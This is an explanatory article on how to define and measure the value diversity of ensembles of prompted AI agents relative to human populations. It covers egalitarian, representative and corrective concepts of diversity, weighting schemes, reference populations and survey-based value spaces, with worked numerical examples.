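# How to define and measure the value diversity of a group of AI agents against a human population

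## Agent ensembles, human populations and what a definition must fix

The value diversity of a group of AI agents is the degree to which the agents together express different moral, political and social values. The concept comes up mostly when the group stands in for people, such as fifty agents instructed to answer as residents of fifty countries, or a panel of simulated citizens that comments on a draft policy. Whoever builds such a group will want to know whether its members differ as much as the people they represent, and in the same ways. Several measures exist, and they rank groups differently because "diverse" can mean widely spread, evenly divided, proportional to a population, complete in coverage or adjustable on request. All of them measure the agents' answers, so they can be used whether or not an AI system really has values.

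### From a model to an ensemble

A large language model takes in text and produces text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it becomes an agent when developers add tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, along with code that lets the model plan over many steps and pursue a goal with little supervision. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent may delegate tasks to other agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that the word "agent" has no settled meaning across fields. They included a product only if it worked with minimal oversight, pursued complex goals, changed things in its environment and coped with loosely specified tasks.

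Research on values mostly uses much simpler agents. Each is a language model with a standing instruction about whom to answer as, and it responds to a survey question with a number. It has no tools and would fail most of the index's tests, so findings about survey-answering agents may not apply to agents that browse, remember and write to one another.

An agent ensemble is a set of agents judged as a single system. Its members can differ in their instructions, their roles or their backbone model, which is the language model an agent runs on. Different products can share the same backbone. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented run on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini).

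### Giving an agent a culture

Researchers usually assign an agent a nationality in its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any question. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tell the model that it is "a respondent from" Brazil, for example, and should answer from the typical values of Brazilian culture. They then ask it questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on social and political attitudes. They keep the prompt short so that the answers depend mostly on what the model already associates with the country, rather than on the prompt's wording.

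Other prompts describe a person. Those in *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) specify country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares three levels of detail: a single line that asks for "an average human being" born and living in the country, a character profile that a model expands from a one-line sketch, and a long form that specifies traits ranging from income and religiosity to exercise habits.

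A hundred agents prompted to answer as the typical Kenyan should agree, because the prompt is meant to elicit the centre of Kenyan opinion, whereas a hundred agents prompted as individual Kenyans, such as a 61-year-old shopkeeper in Mombasa, should disagree about as much as Kenyans do. How much the second group disagrees depends heavily on which personas the designer draws. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a sampler that uses census data so that combinations of age, education, occupation and income are as frequent as they are in the real population. Chae and colleagues' long form is not tied to population data in this way. It draws beliefs and personality traits from the same fixed list for every country, and they concede that this may partly explain why their simulated countries came out so alike.

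### What people use ensembles for

The simplest use of agent ensembles is the simulated survey. Chae and colleagues say the method has spread because synthetic respondents make pilot studies cheap, enlarge samples and reach populations that pollsters seldom visit. Other ensembles help people deliberate. *Plurals* (2024) assembles "simulated social ensembles" of persona agents whose exchanges guide a model's output, but warns that nobody yet has a systematic account of when such personas work. Ensembles can also make decisions. Xu and colleagues had cultural agents vote on public projects in a simulation of participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget.

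On some platforms, agents talk mainly to other agents. According to *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), every participant on the social network Moltbook is a language model that an account holder operates. Simulated networks can be far larger than most experiments. OASIS, for example, supports up to a million agents and reproduces herd effects and group polarization, according to *CHORUS* (2026).

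An ensemble that suits one purpose can be useless for another. A pollster needs opinions in the right proportions, while the organiser of a deliberation may care more that no serious view is left out. Someone testing a product for failures may want unusual combinations of traits to appear far more often than they do in life, and *Persona Generators* (2026) describes a method for building synthetic populations of that kind.

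### Why a score for each agent is not enough

Most evaluations of cultural agents measure value alignment, or how close one agent's answers are to those of the group it represents. Averaging these scores over the ensemble is not enough to measure its value diversity.

Suppose three countries have typical answers of 1, 2 and 3 on a four-point scale, and each is represented by one agent. If all three agents answer 2, two of them miss by one step and the third is exactly right, so the average error is two thirds of a step. If they instead answer 2, 3 and 4, each misses by one step, so the average error is larger. The alignment score is therefore better for the first ensemble, even though it loses every difference between the countries and the second preserves them all.

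Chae and colleagues show that a simulation could erase every difference between countries and still score well on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They took the real answers of six countries to six World Values Survey questions and replaced each country's distribution with the average of all six. These averaged distributions had an error of 0.022. The median error of their language-model simulations was 0.235, more than ten times as large.

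Training can push models in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six models (trained them further) on examples of how people in each country answer survey questions. In every model, alignment rose but the score for differences between cultural personas fell below 11, compared with 37.9 for the human respondents. The tuned models had learned to favour the most common answer, which is a good guess for any one respondent but doesn't reflect the variety of answers in a population.

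Each agent's alignment with its own group still matters. If every agent reproduced its group exactly, the ensemble would also reproduce the differences between groups, so the two kinds of score diverge only because real agents make errors. An ensemble-level score also cannot replace the agent-level one, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show with an example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Two equally large groups choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the two probabilities. A still gets half the answers overall, but the model is badly wrong about both groups.

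### Notation

Number the agents 1 to N and write i for any one of them. On a question with possible answers y, agent i has an answer distribution P_i, where P_i(y) is the probability that the agent gives answer y. Each agent also has a weight w_i, its share of the ensemble, and the weights sum to 1. The ensemble distribution is the weighted average:

P_E(y) = w_1 P_1(y) + w_2 P_2(y) + … + w_N P_N(y)

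The human distribution P_H gives the share of people who choose each answer. It too is often a weighted average, over countries or social groups. Both P_E and P_H are estimates. P_H comes from a sample of respondents, and P_i depends on the extraction method. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three quantities: the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer labels, a tally of its repeated answers, and the percentages it reports when asked.

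### What every definition has to settle

Five choices stand behind any statement that an ensemble is diverse, and papers do not always announce them.

A definition must fix the value space, meaning the questions, scales or categories used to record values and measure the distances between them. Xu and colleagues use 223 questions from the World Values Survey; Chae and colleagues use six from the same survey, on matters such as abortion, trust and national pride. The designer must also decide whether the order of the answers counts. If it does, "never justifiable" is further from "always justifiable" than from "rarely"; otherwise, any two different answers are equally far apart.

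The weight given to each group matters. Xu and colleagues give each country one agent, so New Zealand counts for as much as China. This is reasonable for studying differences between cultures but misleading as a picture of humanity. Wu and Bodhwani stress that the effect of equal weights also depends on how the designer divides the groups, since splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even though nobody's views have changed.

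A definition must also name a reference population, the group of people whose values are compared with the ensemble's. It may be a whole population, a set of countries or a subgroup such as older women in one country. The narrower the group, the fewer respondents each figure is based on. The designer must then decide whether to represent the group by its full spread of answers or by a single typical answer.

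That decision affects the comparison, the rule that turns answers into a verdict. Suppose 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another say yes to a question, and every agent gives its own country's majority answer. If we compare typical answers, the agents differ as the humans do, yes against no. If we compare full distributions, the agents have widened a 20-point gap to 100 points. This may help explain two seemingly contradictory findings. With one-line cultural prompts, Chae and colleagues measured differences between countries at 184 to 501 percent of the human level, while Xu and colleagues, using equally short prompts, found ensembles on a single backbone less diverse than the human reference. The teams also used different models, countries and questions, so the definition probably doesn't fully explain the contrast.

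Finally, a definition must fix when diversity is measured. Compositional diversity is measured when each agent answers alone, and emergent diversity after the agents have interacted. Compositional diversity does not necessarily predict emergent diversity. In Xu and colleagues' tests, agents that saw one another's answers became more similar.

Much of the vocabulary for the comparison comes from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three senses in which an AI system can be pluralistic. A system with Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable ideas, presents every reasonable answer to a question. One with steerable pluralism can faithfully take up a stated perspective on request. One with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as the reference population does. The definitions apply to "a model or system", which could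 include a system with many agents.

### One question, four ensembles

Suppose a town asks its residents how often to close the centre to cars. The four ordered positions are every day (1), at weekends (2), on a few special days (3) and never (4). Fifty percent of residents hold position 1, 30 percent position 2, 15 percent position 3 and 5 percent position 4. Four teams each build an ensemble of 20 equally weighted agents (w_i = 1/20).

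| Ensemble | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 10 agents | 6 agents | 3 agents | 1 agent |
| Balanced | 5 agents | 5 agents | 5 agents | 5 agents |
| Two-camp | 10 agents | none | none | 10 agents |
| Identical samplers | 50% chance for each agent | 30% chance for each agent | 15% chance for each agent | 5% chance for each agent |

Each agent in the first three ensembles gives the same answer every time. The identical samplers are 20 copies of one agent that picks its answer at random each time, with probabilities that match the residents' proportions.

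Three of the four ensembles could be called the most diverse. The mirror matches the town's proportions, but half its agents hold the same position. The balanced ensemble represents all four positions equally, which gives a quarter of the panel to a view that one resident in twenty holds. The two-camp ensemble contains the sharpest conflict, since its two halves are at opposite ends of the scale, but it leaves out the positions of the 45 percent of residents in between.

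The identical samplers have the same ensemble distribution P_E as the mirror, and both equal P_H, so any measure that uses only P_E must give the two the same score. But the samplers' answers differ only by chance. They lack between-agent diversity, which means differences between agents that would persist if they were asked again. Real ensembles also contain some of this random variation. When Xu and colleagues gave five agents the same Chinese identity and the same backbone, the agents still scored above zero for diversity. Chance also makes the samplers unreliable in a single round. The probability that none of the 20 picks position 4 is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent, whereas the mirror always has one agent that wants the cars to stay.

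## Balanced, representative and corrective diversity, and the choice of reference population

The mirror and the balanced ensemble contain the same four positions and differ only in how many agents hold each. The purpose of the diversity determines whether half the panel or a quarter of it should want the centre closed every day. Philosophers and social scientists have argued for decades about the same problem in juries, research teams and expert panels, and their distinctions apply fairly well to AI agents.

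### Context, concept and measure

*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) separates context, concept and measure, which people conflate when they call a group diverse. The context is the background situation, which suggests the attributes that matter, such as religion at a festival or specialism on a scientific panel. The concept is an understanding of what makes a group diverse, whatever the attribute. The measure is a formula that quantifies the concept.

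A concept of diversity usually has several reasonable measures, so two researchers can agree on the concept and still report different scores. A more serious problem is that researchers who pick a formula because everyone else uses it also adopt its concept of diversity without having chosen it. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), who apply the scheme to machine learning in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, repeat a complaint from the diversity literature that most uses of the popular formulas are due to convention.

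### Three concepts

In April 2017 about 50,000 people, most of them Sikhs, attended the Vancouver parade for Vaisakhi, a harvest and New Year festival. Steel and colleagues ask whether the crowd was diverse. It wasn't diverse in the sense of an even spread over religions, but it was in two other senses. The main Sikh sects of North America attended in proportion to their size, and most of the crowd, unlike most of Canada, was not Christian.

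Under the egalitarian concept, a group is diverse to the extent that its members are spread evenly over the categories. Steel and colleagues take the details from Teachman's 1980 criteria. Diversity is lowest when everyone falls into one category and highest when each of n categories holds 1/n of the group. An even split over more categories is more diverse than an even split over fewer. The balanced ensemble has the highest possible score.

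Under the representative concept, a group is more diverse the more closely its distribution over the categories matches that of a chosen reference population. The mirror's distribution exactly matches that of the town's residents.

The third concept, which Steel and colleagues call normic, is the corrective one. It treats one category as the norm in the reference population, and a group is more diverse the fewer of its members belong to that category. The norm need not be the largest category. In a patriarchal society with slightly more women than men, men could still be the norm because they hold the power. Oddly, a group whose members all belong to one category can be maximally diverse, and so can a single person. Steel and colleagues found the concept in everyday use by searching for phrases such as "diverse scientist", which make no sense on an egalitarian reading.

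In the town, the corrective score depends on which position we treat as the norm. If it is the most common one, closing the centre every day, then half of the mirror's agents and three quarters of the balanced ensemble's depart from it. If drivers have always run the council and the norm is instead "never", which only 5 percent of residents hold, then 95 percent of the mirror's agents depart from it, and the mirror scores higher than the balanced ensemble.

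An egalitarian score needs no data about people once the categories are fixed, so it is easy to compute for an ensemble but also easy to over-interpret. The other two concepts require a reference population for comparison. The two-camp ensemble scores highest on a fourth concept, which the organisational researchers Harrison and Klein call "separation". Separation depends on how far apart the members stand and is greatest when a group splits equally between opposite extremes. Steel and colleagues prefer to make similarity between categories an optional addition to any of the three concepts.

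### One population, two lopsided groups

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga illustrate the differences with a population of four ethnic groups, here called A, B, C and D, whose shares are 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent. They compare a group with shares of 60, 20, 20 and 0 percent to one with shares of 0, 20, 20 and 60 percent.

They give no scores, but standard formulas can be used to calculate them. Blau's index, an egalitarian measure, is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, which equals the probability that two members drawn at random (with replacement) come from different categories. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. This is the fraction of the group that would have to change category to match the population, so a lower figure means a more representative group. For the corrective concept, if A is the norm, the simplest score is the share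 of members outside A.

| Group | Shares of A, B, C, D | Blau's index | Distance from population | Share outside A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as population | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Even | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Mostly A | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mostly D | 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The two lopsided groups tie on Blau's index because the formula ignores which category holds which share. (Ecologists turn indices of this kind into an effective number of categories, which would tie as well.)

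By Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's own definition, the mostly-D group is the less representative of the two groups, since it leaves out the largest part of the population and triples the share of another. They write that it might be seen as the more representative. This looks like a slip, but it doesn't affect their main point, which concerns power. If members of A have long held most positions of influence and members of D have been shut out, in some settings we would call the mostly-D group the more diverse of the two.

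The share outside A captures that judgement only crudely, because a group drawn entirely from B would also score 1.00, with nobody from D in it. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga mention an alternative, comparing the group with an ideal distribution that favours the excluded category, but then somebody has to specify the ideal. They found few published measures of corrective diversity. Most researchers who care about it put extra weight on some categories in an egalitarian formula.

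### Reasons for each concept, and an objection

The political argument for egalitarian diversity is equal participation. The epistemic argument is that a varied group searches more widely, which improves its knowledge and decisions. In a model by Hong and Page, each agent has its own way of representing the possible solutions to a problem and its own method for searching them. When one agent gets stuck, another continues from that point, until no agent can improve the result. Under certain conditions, a team drawn at random from a varied pool outperforms a team of the best individual performers, whose methods overlap.

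This argument requires agents that think differently, which including equal numbers from each group does not guarantee. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) describes three groups that each have several pieces of knowledge, and a system that presents only one piece from each, so every group is represented but most of the knowledge is missing. Similarly, an ensemble with one agent per country, each giving its country's most common answer, leaves out the dissenters within every country.

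Another objection to equal presence is that it overstates unfounded views. Critics have long faulted journalists, for example, for giving climate sceptics as much attention as mainstream climate scientists. Representative diversity is usually defended on political grounds, as a source of democratic legitimacy. Steel and colleagues conclude that when evidence has produced a lopsided distribution of opinion, there is also an epistemic reason to preserve that distribution. They add that the result depends on the reference population, because climate scientists and the general public hold very different mixtures of views.

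The objection applies less clearly to values. It works for the climate example because the rare view is badly supported by evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence on whether divorce is justifiable, so the rarity of an answer to that question doesn't suggest that it is mistaken. Many survey questions mix fact and value, and the objection applies to the factual part. For the value part, any objection to the extra weight that a balanced ensemble gives rare views has to be about whether that weight is legitimate.

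The political case for corrective diversity rests on social justice and inclusion. The epistemic case comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy which holds that members of marginalised groups are, in some settings, better placed to see how unjust institutions work. Steel and colleagues give the example of a panel on sexual harassment in a field dominated by white men, where a group of women would be more likely to produce effective proposals. Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, observes that arguments for including subordinated groups in science typically rely on a causal mechanism that is often left unstated. The mechanism matters because the claim that variety helps supports a mixed panel, while the claim that some people know more supports a panel weighted towards them.

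Standpoint theory gives rather little support to ensembles of prompted agents. According to Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, people reach a standpoint by actively engaging with the problems a group faces, not automatically by belonging to the group, and whether it brings better knowledge in a given case is an empirical question. An agent told in one line to answer as a member of an excluded minority has the label and whatever the backbone model associates with it. Such an agent may still be useful, but the argument for including the people themselves does not show that it is.

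Confusing the concepts can make an experiment's results hard to interpret. Steel and colleagues discuss a review by Joshi and Roh, who found that added gender diversity was more likely to cause friction in mostly male settings than in balanced ones. The reviewers inferred that diversity does less harm where a group is already balanced. If that were right, adding a few men to an almost entirely female team should cause friction too, but one cannot tell from the data whether it does. The friction might come from uniformity as such or from the numerical dominance of a powerful group. The same ambiguity would arise in a test of agent ensembles if every uniform ensemble also held, say, American values.

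### Mixtures

Designers can combine the concepts if they say so. In 2007 the Canadian province of British Columbia created the BC BioLibrary, which stores human tissue for research. Its ethics were discussed in deliberative mini-publics, in which ordinary citizens study an issue, discuss it and advise the decision-makers. The organisers recruited roughly in line with the census, but gave at least two places each to First Nations people and to people with genetic or chronic disabilities. This was more than each group's proportional share, because the policy might affect these groups disproportionately. Steel and colleagues classify this as a hybrid of the representative and normic concepts. They also describe a version that takes its categories from the population but gives each an equal share, which is how the balanced ensemble was built.

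Citizens' panels are small, and a strictly proportional panel of 25 would include, on average, only 0.5 members of a group that makes up 2 percent of the population. An ensemble can partly avoid this problem, because its designer can include two agents for the small group and set their weights w_i so that together they count for 2 percent of P_E. This works for simulated surveys but less well for deliberation, where agents respond to each other's full messages regardless of weight.

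### Whose values are the reference?

Changing the reference population can change whether a group counts as representative. Steel and colleagues imagine an engineering department whose staff match the gender balance of recent engineering PhDs but not that of the university's undergraduates. Both comparisons are legitimate, because the PhDs are roughly the people the department could have hired, and the undergraduates are closer to the people a university serves.

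For an ensemble meant to represent the whole world, the obvious reference is the world's population, with every person counted equally. Based on the 2026 figures in Worldometer's *most populous countries*, more than a third of the agents would then answer as Indians or Chinese. Counting each country equally instead keeps small cultures represented, but it treats the country as the natural unit of culture. Wu and Bodhwani point out that linguistic and religious communities cross borders and that countries are internally diverse.

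The reference population can be narrower when the task is narrower. A national ministry can reasonably compare the agents only with its own country's population, and a pension office might want to use a subgroup, such as people over 60. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a national average and an estimate for one age group are different targets, even when both come from the same survey.

A company would probably choose the users of its service as the reference population. That makes sense for predicting what customers will say, but it leaves out people the service has priced out, offended or never reached. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga list previous applicants among the possible references for an admissions decision, though that group may also leave out people who didn't apply because they expected a rejection.

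The people affected by a decision often have the best moral claim to be the reference population, but they are the hardest to count. Suppose that one commuter drives into the town for every two residents, and that all the commuters want the centre never to close. Among everyone affected, the four positions now have shares of 33, 20, 10 and 37 percent. The mirror's distance from this population is 0.32, and the balanced ensemble's is 0.20. Although no agent has changed its answer, the balanced ensemble, which looked unrepresentative when only residents counted, is now more representative than the mirror.

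### Five countries, two sets of weights

Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments with agents for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and took the most common answer in each country as the human reference. They chose these countries because they differ substantially. The table compares the equal weights they gave the countries with weights by population. The population figures are Worldometer's for 2026, except New Zealand's, which is from Trading Economics and is for December 2025. The figures for China, Nigeria and Brazil agree with the United Nations projections in *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*.

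| Country | Population (millions) | Equal weight | Weight by population | Equal weight ÷ population weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,412.9 | 20% | 70.4% | 0.28 |
| Nigeria | 242.4 | 20% | 12.1% | 1.7 |
| Brazil | 213.6 | 20% | 10.6% | 1.9 |
| Mexico | 133.0 | 20% | 6.6% | 3.0 |
| New Zealand | 5.3 | 20% | 0.3% | 75 |

Under equal weights, one New Zealander counts for as much as about 265 people in China. Switching from equal weights to population weights moves half of the total weight. If the Chinese agent says yes to a question and the other four say no, the ensemble is 20 percent in favour under equal weights and 70 percent under population weights.

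The population figures matter much less than the choice of scheme. *List of countries and dependencies by population* gives official national statistics for the four larger countries, including a 2023 projection for Nigeria that is almost 19 million lower. Using these statistics changes no country's share by as much as one percentage point. Counting only people old enough to answer a survey would matter more, since about 40 percent of Nigerians are under 15, compared with 15 percent of Chinese people.

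Weights also affect scores that compare the agents in pairs. Five countries form ten pairs, and China and New Zealand are each in four of them, so each country's pairs make up 40 percent of an unweighted average. If we weight each pair by the chance of drawing it when we pick two people from different countries at random, pairs with China make up 88 percent of the average and pairs with New Zealand about 1 percent. The score would then mostly measure how much the other countries differ from China.

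Weighting countries by population works poorly when each agent gives its country's typical answer. If 55 percent of people in China answer yes to a question and everyone in the other four countries answers no, a population-weighted ensemble of typical agents shows 70 percent support, although only 39 percent of the people would answer yes. Counting each person equally therefore requires each country's full distribution of answers. Equal country weights fit typical answers better, because both treat the culture as the unit.

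Population weights also work only if the groups don't overlap. An ensemble with agents for Nigerians, women and Muslims has no correct set of headcount weights, since some people belong to all three groups. Wu and Bodhwani note more generally that a weighted average recovers the population's opinion only if every person belongs to exactly one group.

### Crossing the objective with the reference

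Wu and Bodhwani classify research on pluralism in language models in two layers, by objective and by human reference. The objective can be Overton, steerable or distributional pluralism. The reference can be an undivided aggregate population, a country or region, or a subgroup. They collected 70 works available by October 2026 and included 29 in a matrix of the two layers, requiring each to specify both an objective and an empirically grounded human reference. Some papers belong in several cells, so the matrix has 38 assignments.

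| Objective | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 14 | 38 |

These counts come from one collection of papers, and Wu and Bodhwani did not have a second coder check the assignments. The pattern is much the same among the peer-reviewed papers, which have 2 Overton, 10 steerable and 12 distributional assignments.

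The rows only partly match the three concepts of diversity. Distributional pluralism is representative diversity applied to answers. Overton pluralism, like balanced diversity, aims to include every position, but it doesn't require equal shares. Corrective diversity has no row, although Wu and Bodhwani accept that a deliberation assistant may choose to bring neglected perspectives forward. They ask only that its evaluators say whether the system is estimating the human distribution or changing it. By that standard, giving China and New Zealand equal weights changes the distribution, and researchers who do this should say so.

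Three cells are empty. The coding rules explain much of the gap for steerable pluralism with an aggregate population, because an instruction to take up a general perspective usually doesn't name a population to check the result against. The two Overton gaps are more informative. None of the papers tests whether a system presents the range of views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that would put one contested question to several well-sampled groups, collect each group's views, and record which of those views each of the other groups finds relevant or defensible. The data would separate views accepted almost everywhere from views supported in only one group, a distinction that an ensemble of national agents would have to make.

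## Which value space to measure in

After choosing a reference population, the designer needs a value space, which is a common format for recording the values of both the people and the agents. The same group of agents can look diverse in one value space and uniform in another. For example, if fifty agents disagree about God but agree about taxes, their diversity score depends on how many of the questions are about God.

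### Seven ways to record values

| Value space | What it records | What distance means |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey items | A person's answer to each of a few hundred questions | Steps apart on a scale, or just same or different, combined over questions |
| Inglehart–Welzel map | Two summary scores, usually for a country | Straight-line distance on a plane |
| Schwartz's basic values | The priority a person gives to each of ten values | Difference in priorities, with opposed values furthest apart |
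| Hofstede's dimensions | Up to six scores for a country | Difference between national scores |
| Moral foundations | How much each of several moral concerns matters to a person | Difference in those weights |
| Free text | Values that a coder finds in what someone writes | Whatever the coder's categories make it |
| Choices in tasks | What someone picks when options compete | How little two sets of choices overlap |

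The World Values Survey is the usual choice because it has so much data about people. It has run in seven waves since 1981 and covers more than 90 countries, as Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) note in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. It records individuals' answers, so a designer can work with the full distribution for a country or a subgroup. However, the survey has no rule for combining the questions.

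The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced much of this material to a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. The map makes large errors easy to see. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a test by Tao and colleagues in which five GPT models all landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For the later models, naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries.

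Describing each population with only two numbers can also hide large differences between populations. *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) measures cultural distances between countries on an index from 0 to 1. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), so a chart of those two distances places them close together. But the distance between Sweden and Colombia is 0.261, which is larger than the distance between the United States and any country in the study.

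The psychologist Shalom Schwartz gives the most explicit account of what distance between values means. His *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) distinguishes ten types of value by the goal behind each and assesses the scheme with 97 samples from 44 countries. The ten form a circle on which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. An agent that prizes tradition is therefore close to one that prizes security and far from one that prizes stimulation. A measure that treated the ten as unrelated categories would count both differences as equal.

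Moral foundations theory divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It covers less than the World Values Survey, which measures confidence in parliament, for example. We also cannot assume that the systems are interchangeable. Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz examine empirically how strongly a person's position on Inglehart's or Welzel's dimensions is associated with their position on Schwartz's. Where the association is weak, an ensemble could be diverse on one system but not on another.

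Free text avoids fixed answer options, but a person or model has to interpret it. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, used stories to give agents their values. They generated 84 ethical dilemmas, a human labeller marked the Schwartz values at stake in each, and a language model wrote a matching narrative. A second model discarded the implausible narratives, and the agents then extracted their own values from the rest. The resulting profiles are fuller than a one-word label, but a person and two models have shaped them before anyone compares the agents. Measuring values from text has the same problem, because a coder has to decide which statements express the same value.

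Tasks force trade-offs that people can avoid on rating scales. A respondent can rate both security and the environment as very important, but a voter with few votes may have to drop one. Xu and colleagues turned each of the survey's 13 value dimensions into a public project for their budgeting simulation and had every agent approve four.

### Why Hofstede's scores cannot describe a spread

Geert Hofstede derived his original dimensions, such as individualism and deference to power, from surveys of IBM staff between 1967 and 1973. Each country has one score per dimension, so the scores don't show how much people within a country differ. Brazil and Turkey score similarly on most dimensions, including individualism (38 and 37), but Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that Brazilians' beliefs vary more than Turks' do.

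The scores can't show how much people within a country differ because they are national averages. A score of 38 fits a country where everyone is at 38 and also a country where half the people are at 0 and half at 76. Combining the dimensions doesn't help, since the most popular formula, by Kogut and Singh, also ignores variation within countries. It takes the squared difference between two countries' scores on each dimension, divides it by the variance of that dimension across countries, and averages the results.

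Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) report in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* that Hofstede told critics his model suits only comparisons between nations. Treating a national average as a description of each citizen is known as the ecological fallacy. For an ensemble, Hofstede's figures could at most suggest where the centre of a group of Brazilian agents should lie, not how far apart those agents should be.

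### Most variation lies within countries

Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80 percent of the variation in values lies within countries. Country explains even less of the variation in answers to single questions. Hofstede estimated its share at 4.2 percent, and Gerhart and Fang's re-analysis of his data found 1 to 7 percent. Measurement error probably accounts for part of the difference between these results and the pooled one, because careless answers add to the variation within countries, and averaging several questions removes some of that noise.

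*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) analysed three surveys with about 169,000 respondents in total and found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter. People nearly everywhere rated values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important. Only conformity values seemed well suited to measuring culture as something a society shares. So if all the agents in an ensemble value autonomy, they may simply be reproducing a human consensus.

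The index that Muthukrishna and colleagues use, the cultural fixation index, comes from population genetics. It compares Blau's index, the chance that two people drawn at random differ, for the combined population of two countries (H_T) with its average within each country (H_g):

F = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

Suppose 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in an equally large one answer yes to a question. Then H_T is 0.50, H_g is 0.48 and F is 0.04, so only 4 percent of the variation lies between the countries. F is 0 when the two countries have identical distributions of answers and 1 when each country is unanimous and the two disagree.

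Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged the index over many World Values Survey questions, using data from 170,247 people in 80 countries. The right-hand column below shows the split on a single yes/no question that would give the same figure, with one country as far above 50 percent as the other is below it.

| Pair | Index | Equivalent split on one question |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 0.026 | 58% against 42% |
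| United States and China | 0.150 | 69% against 31% |
| China and Nigeria | 0.222 | 74% against 26% |
| United States and Egypt | 0.234 | 74% against 26% |

Egypt is the country furthest from the United States in the data, and even for this pair, more than three quarters of the variation is within countries.

This is a problem for an ensemble with one agent per country. If each agent gives exactly its country's average answer, the ensemble has only the between-country part of the human variance, which Taras and colleagues estimate at about a fifth of the total. If each agent instead gives its country's majority answer, the ensemble exaggerates the gap between countries. In the 60–40 example, all of the ensemble's variation is between countries, compared with only 4 percent of the human variation.

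A single agent also represents some countries better than others. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that the mean distance between regions was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Indian regions are, on average, further apart than the United States and Brazil (0.072). Based on these figures, an ensemble with several Indian agents and one American agent would make more sense than one with a single agent from each country.

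Taras and colleagues suggest that professions or social classes may be better units of culture than countries. Using them could help, but adding demographic labels to a prompt has limits. Hu and Collier, cited by Czolgowski and Iyasele, found that variables such as gender, age and education explained less than 10 percent of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. Two people with the same profile usually still disagree about a lot. The designer therefore needs several agents per profile, and individual-level data to decide how much those agents should differ.

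### Does a question mean the same thing everywhere?

Comparisons between countries assume measurement invariance, which means that a question or scale works the same way in each country. Statisticians distinguish three levels. The weakest requires the same questions to reflect the same value everywhere, so that prayer and belief in God, for example, both reflect religiosity. The second also requires a given rise in religiosity to change the answers by the same amount in each country. The strictest also requires equally religious people in different countries to give the same answers on average. Only this level justifies comparing averages directly.

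Researchers disagree about whether the World Values Survey needs to meet this standard. Critics argue that its value indices often fail the tests across many countries, so a gap between two national scores may come from translation or from habits of answering. Defenders reply that the tests are too strict for national averages, because individual quirks largely cancel out, and that an index should be judged by how well it predicts facts outside the survey. Averaging does reduce random quirks, but it doesn't remove a translation error that shifts everyone's answers the same way, and an index can predict well overall while misplacing particular countries. The defence is also weaker when comparing the spread of agents with the spread of people, because that comparison relies on individual answers rather than national averages.

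Researchers can remove some of the problem by recoding answers. Muthukrishna and colleagues merged "very important" with "rather important", and "not very" with "not at all", so that a national tendency to give strong answers would not count as a difference in values. They kept midpoints separate. This recoding also removes real differences in strength of feeling, which they concede their data could not separate from that tendency. Applied to an ensemble, it makes an agent for whom religion is very important identical to one for whom it is rather important.

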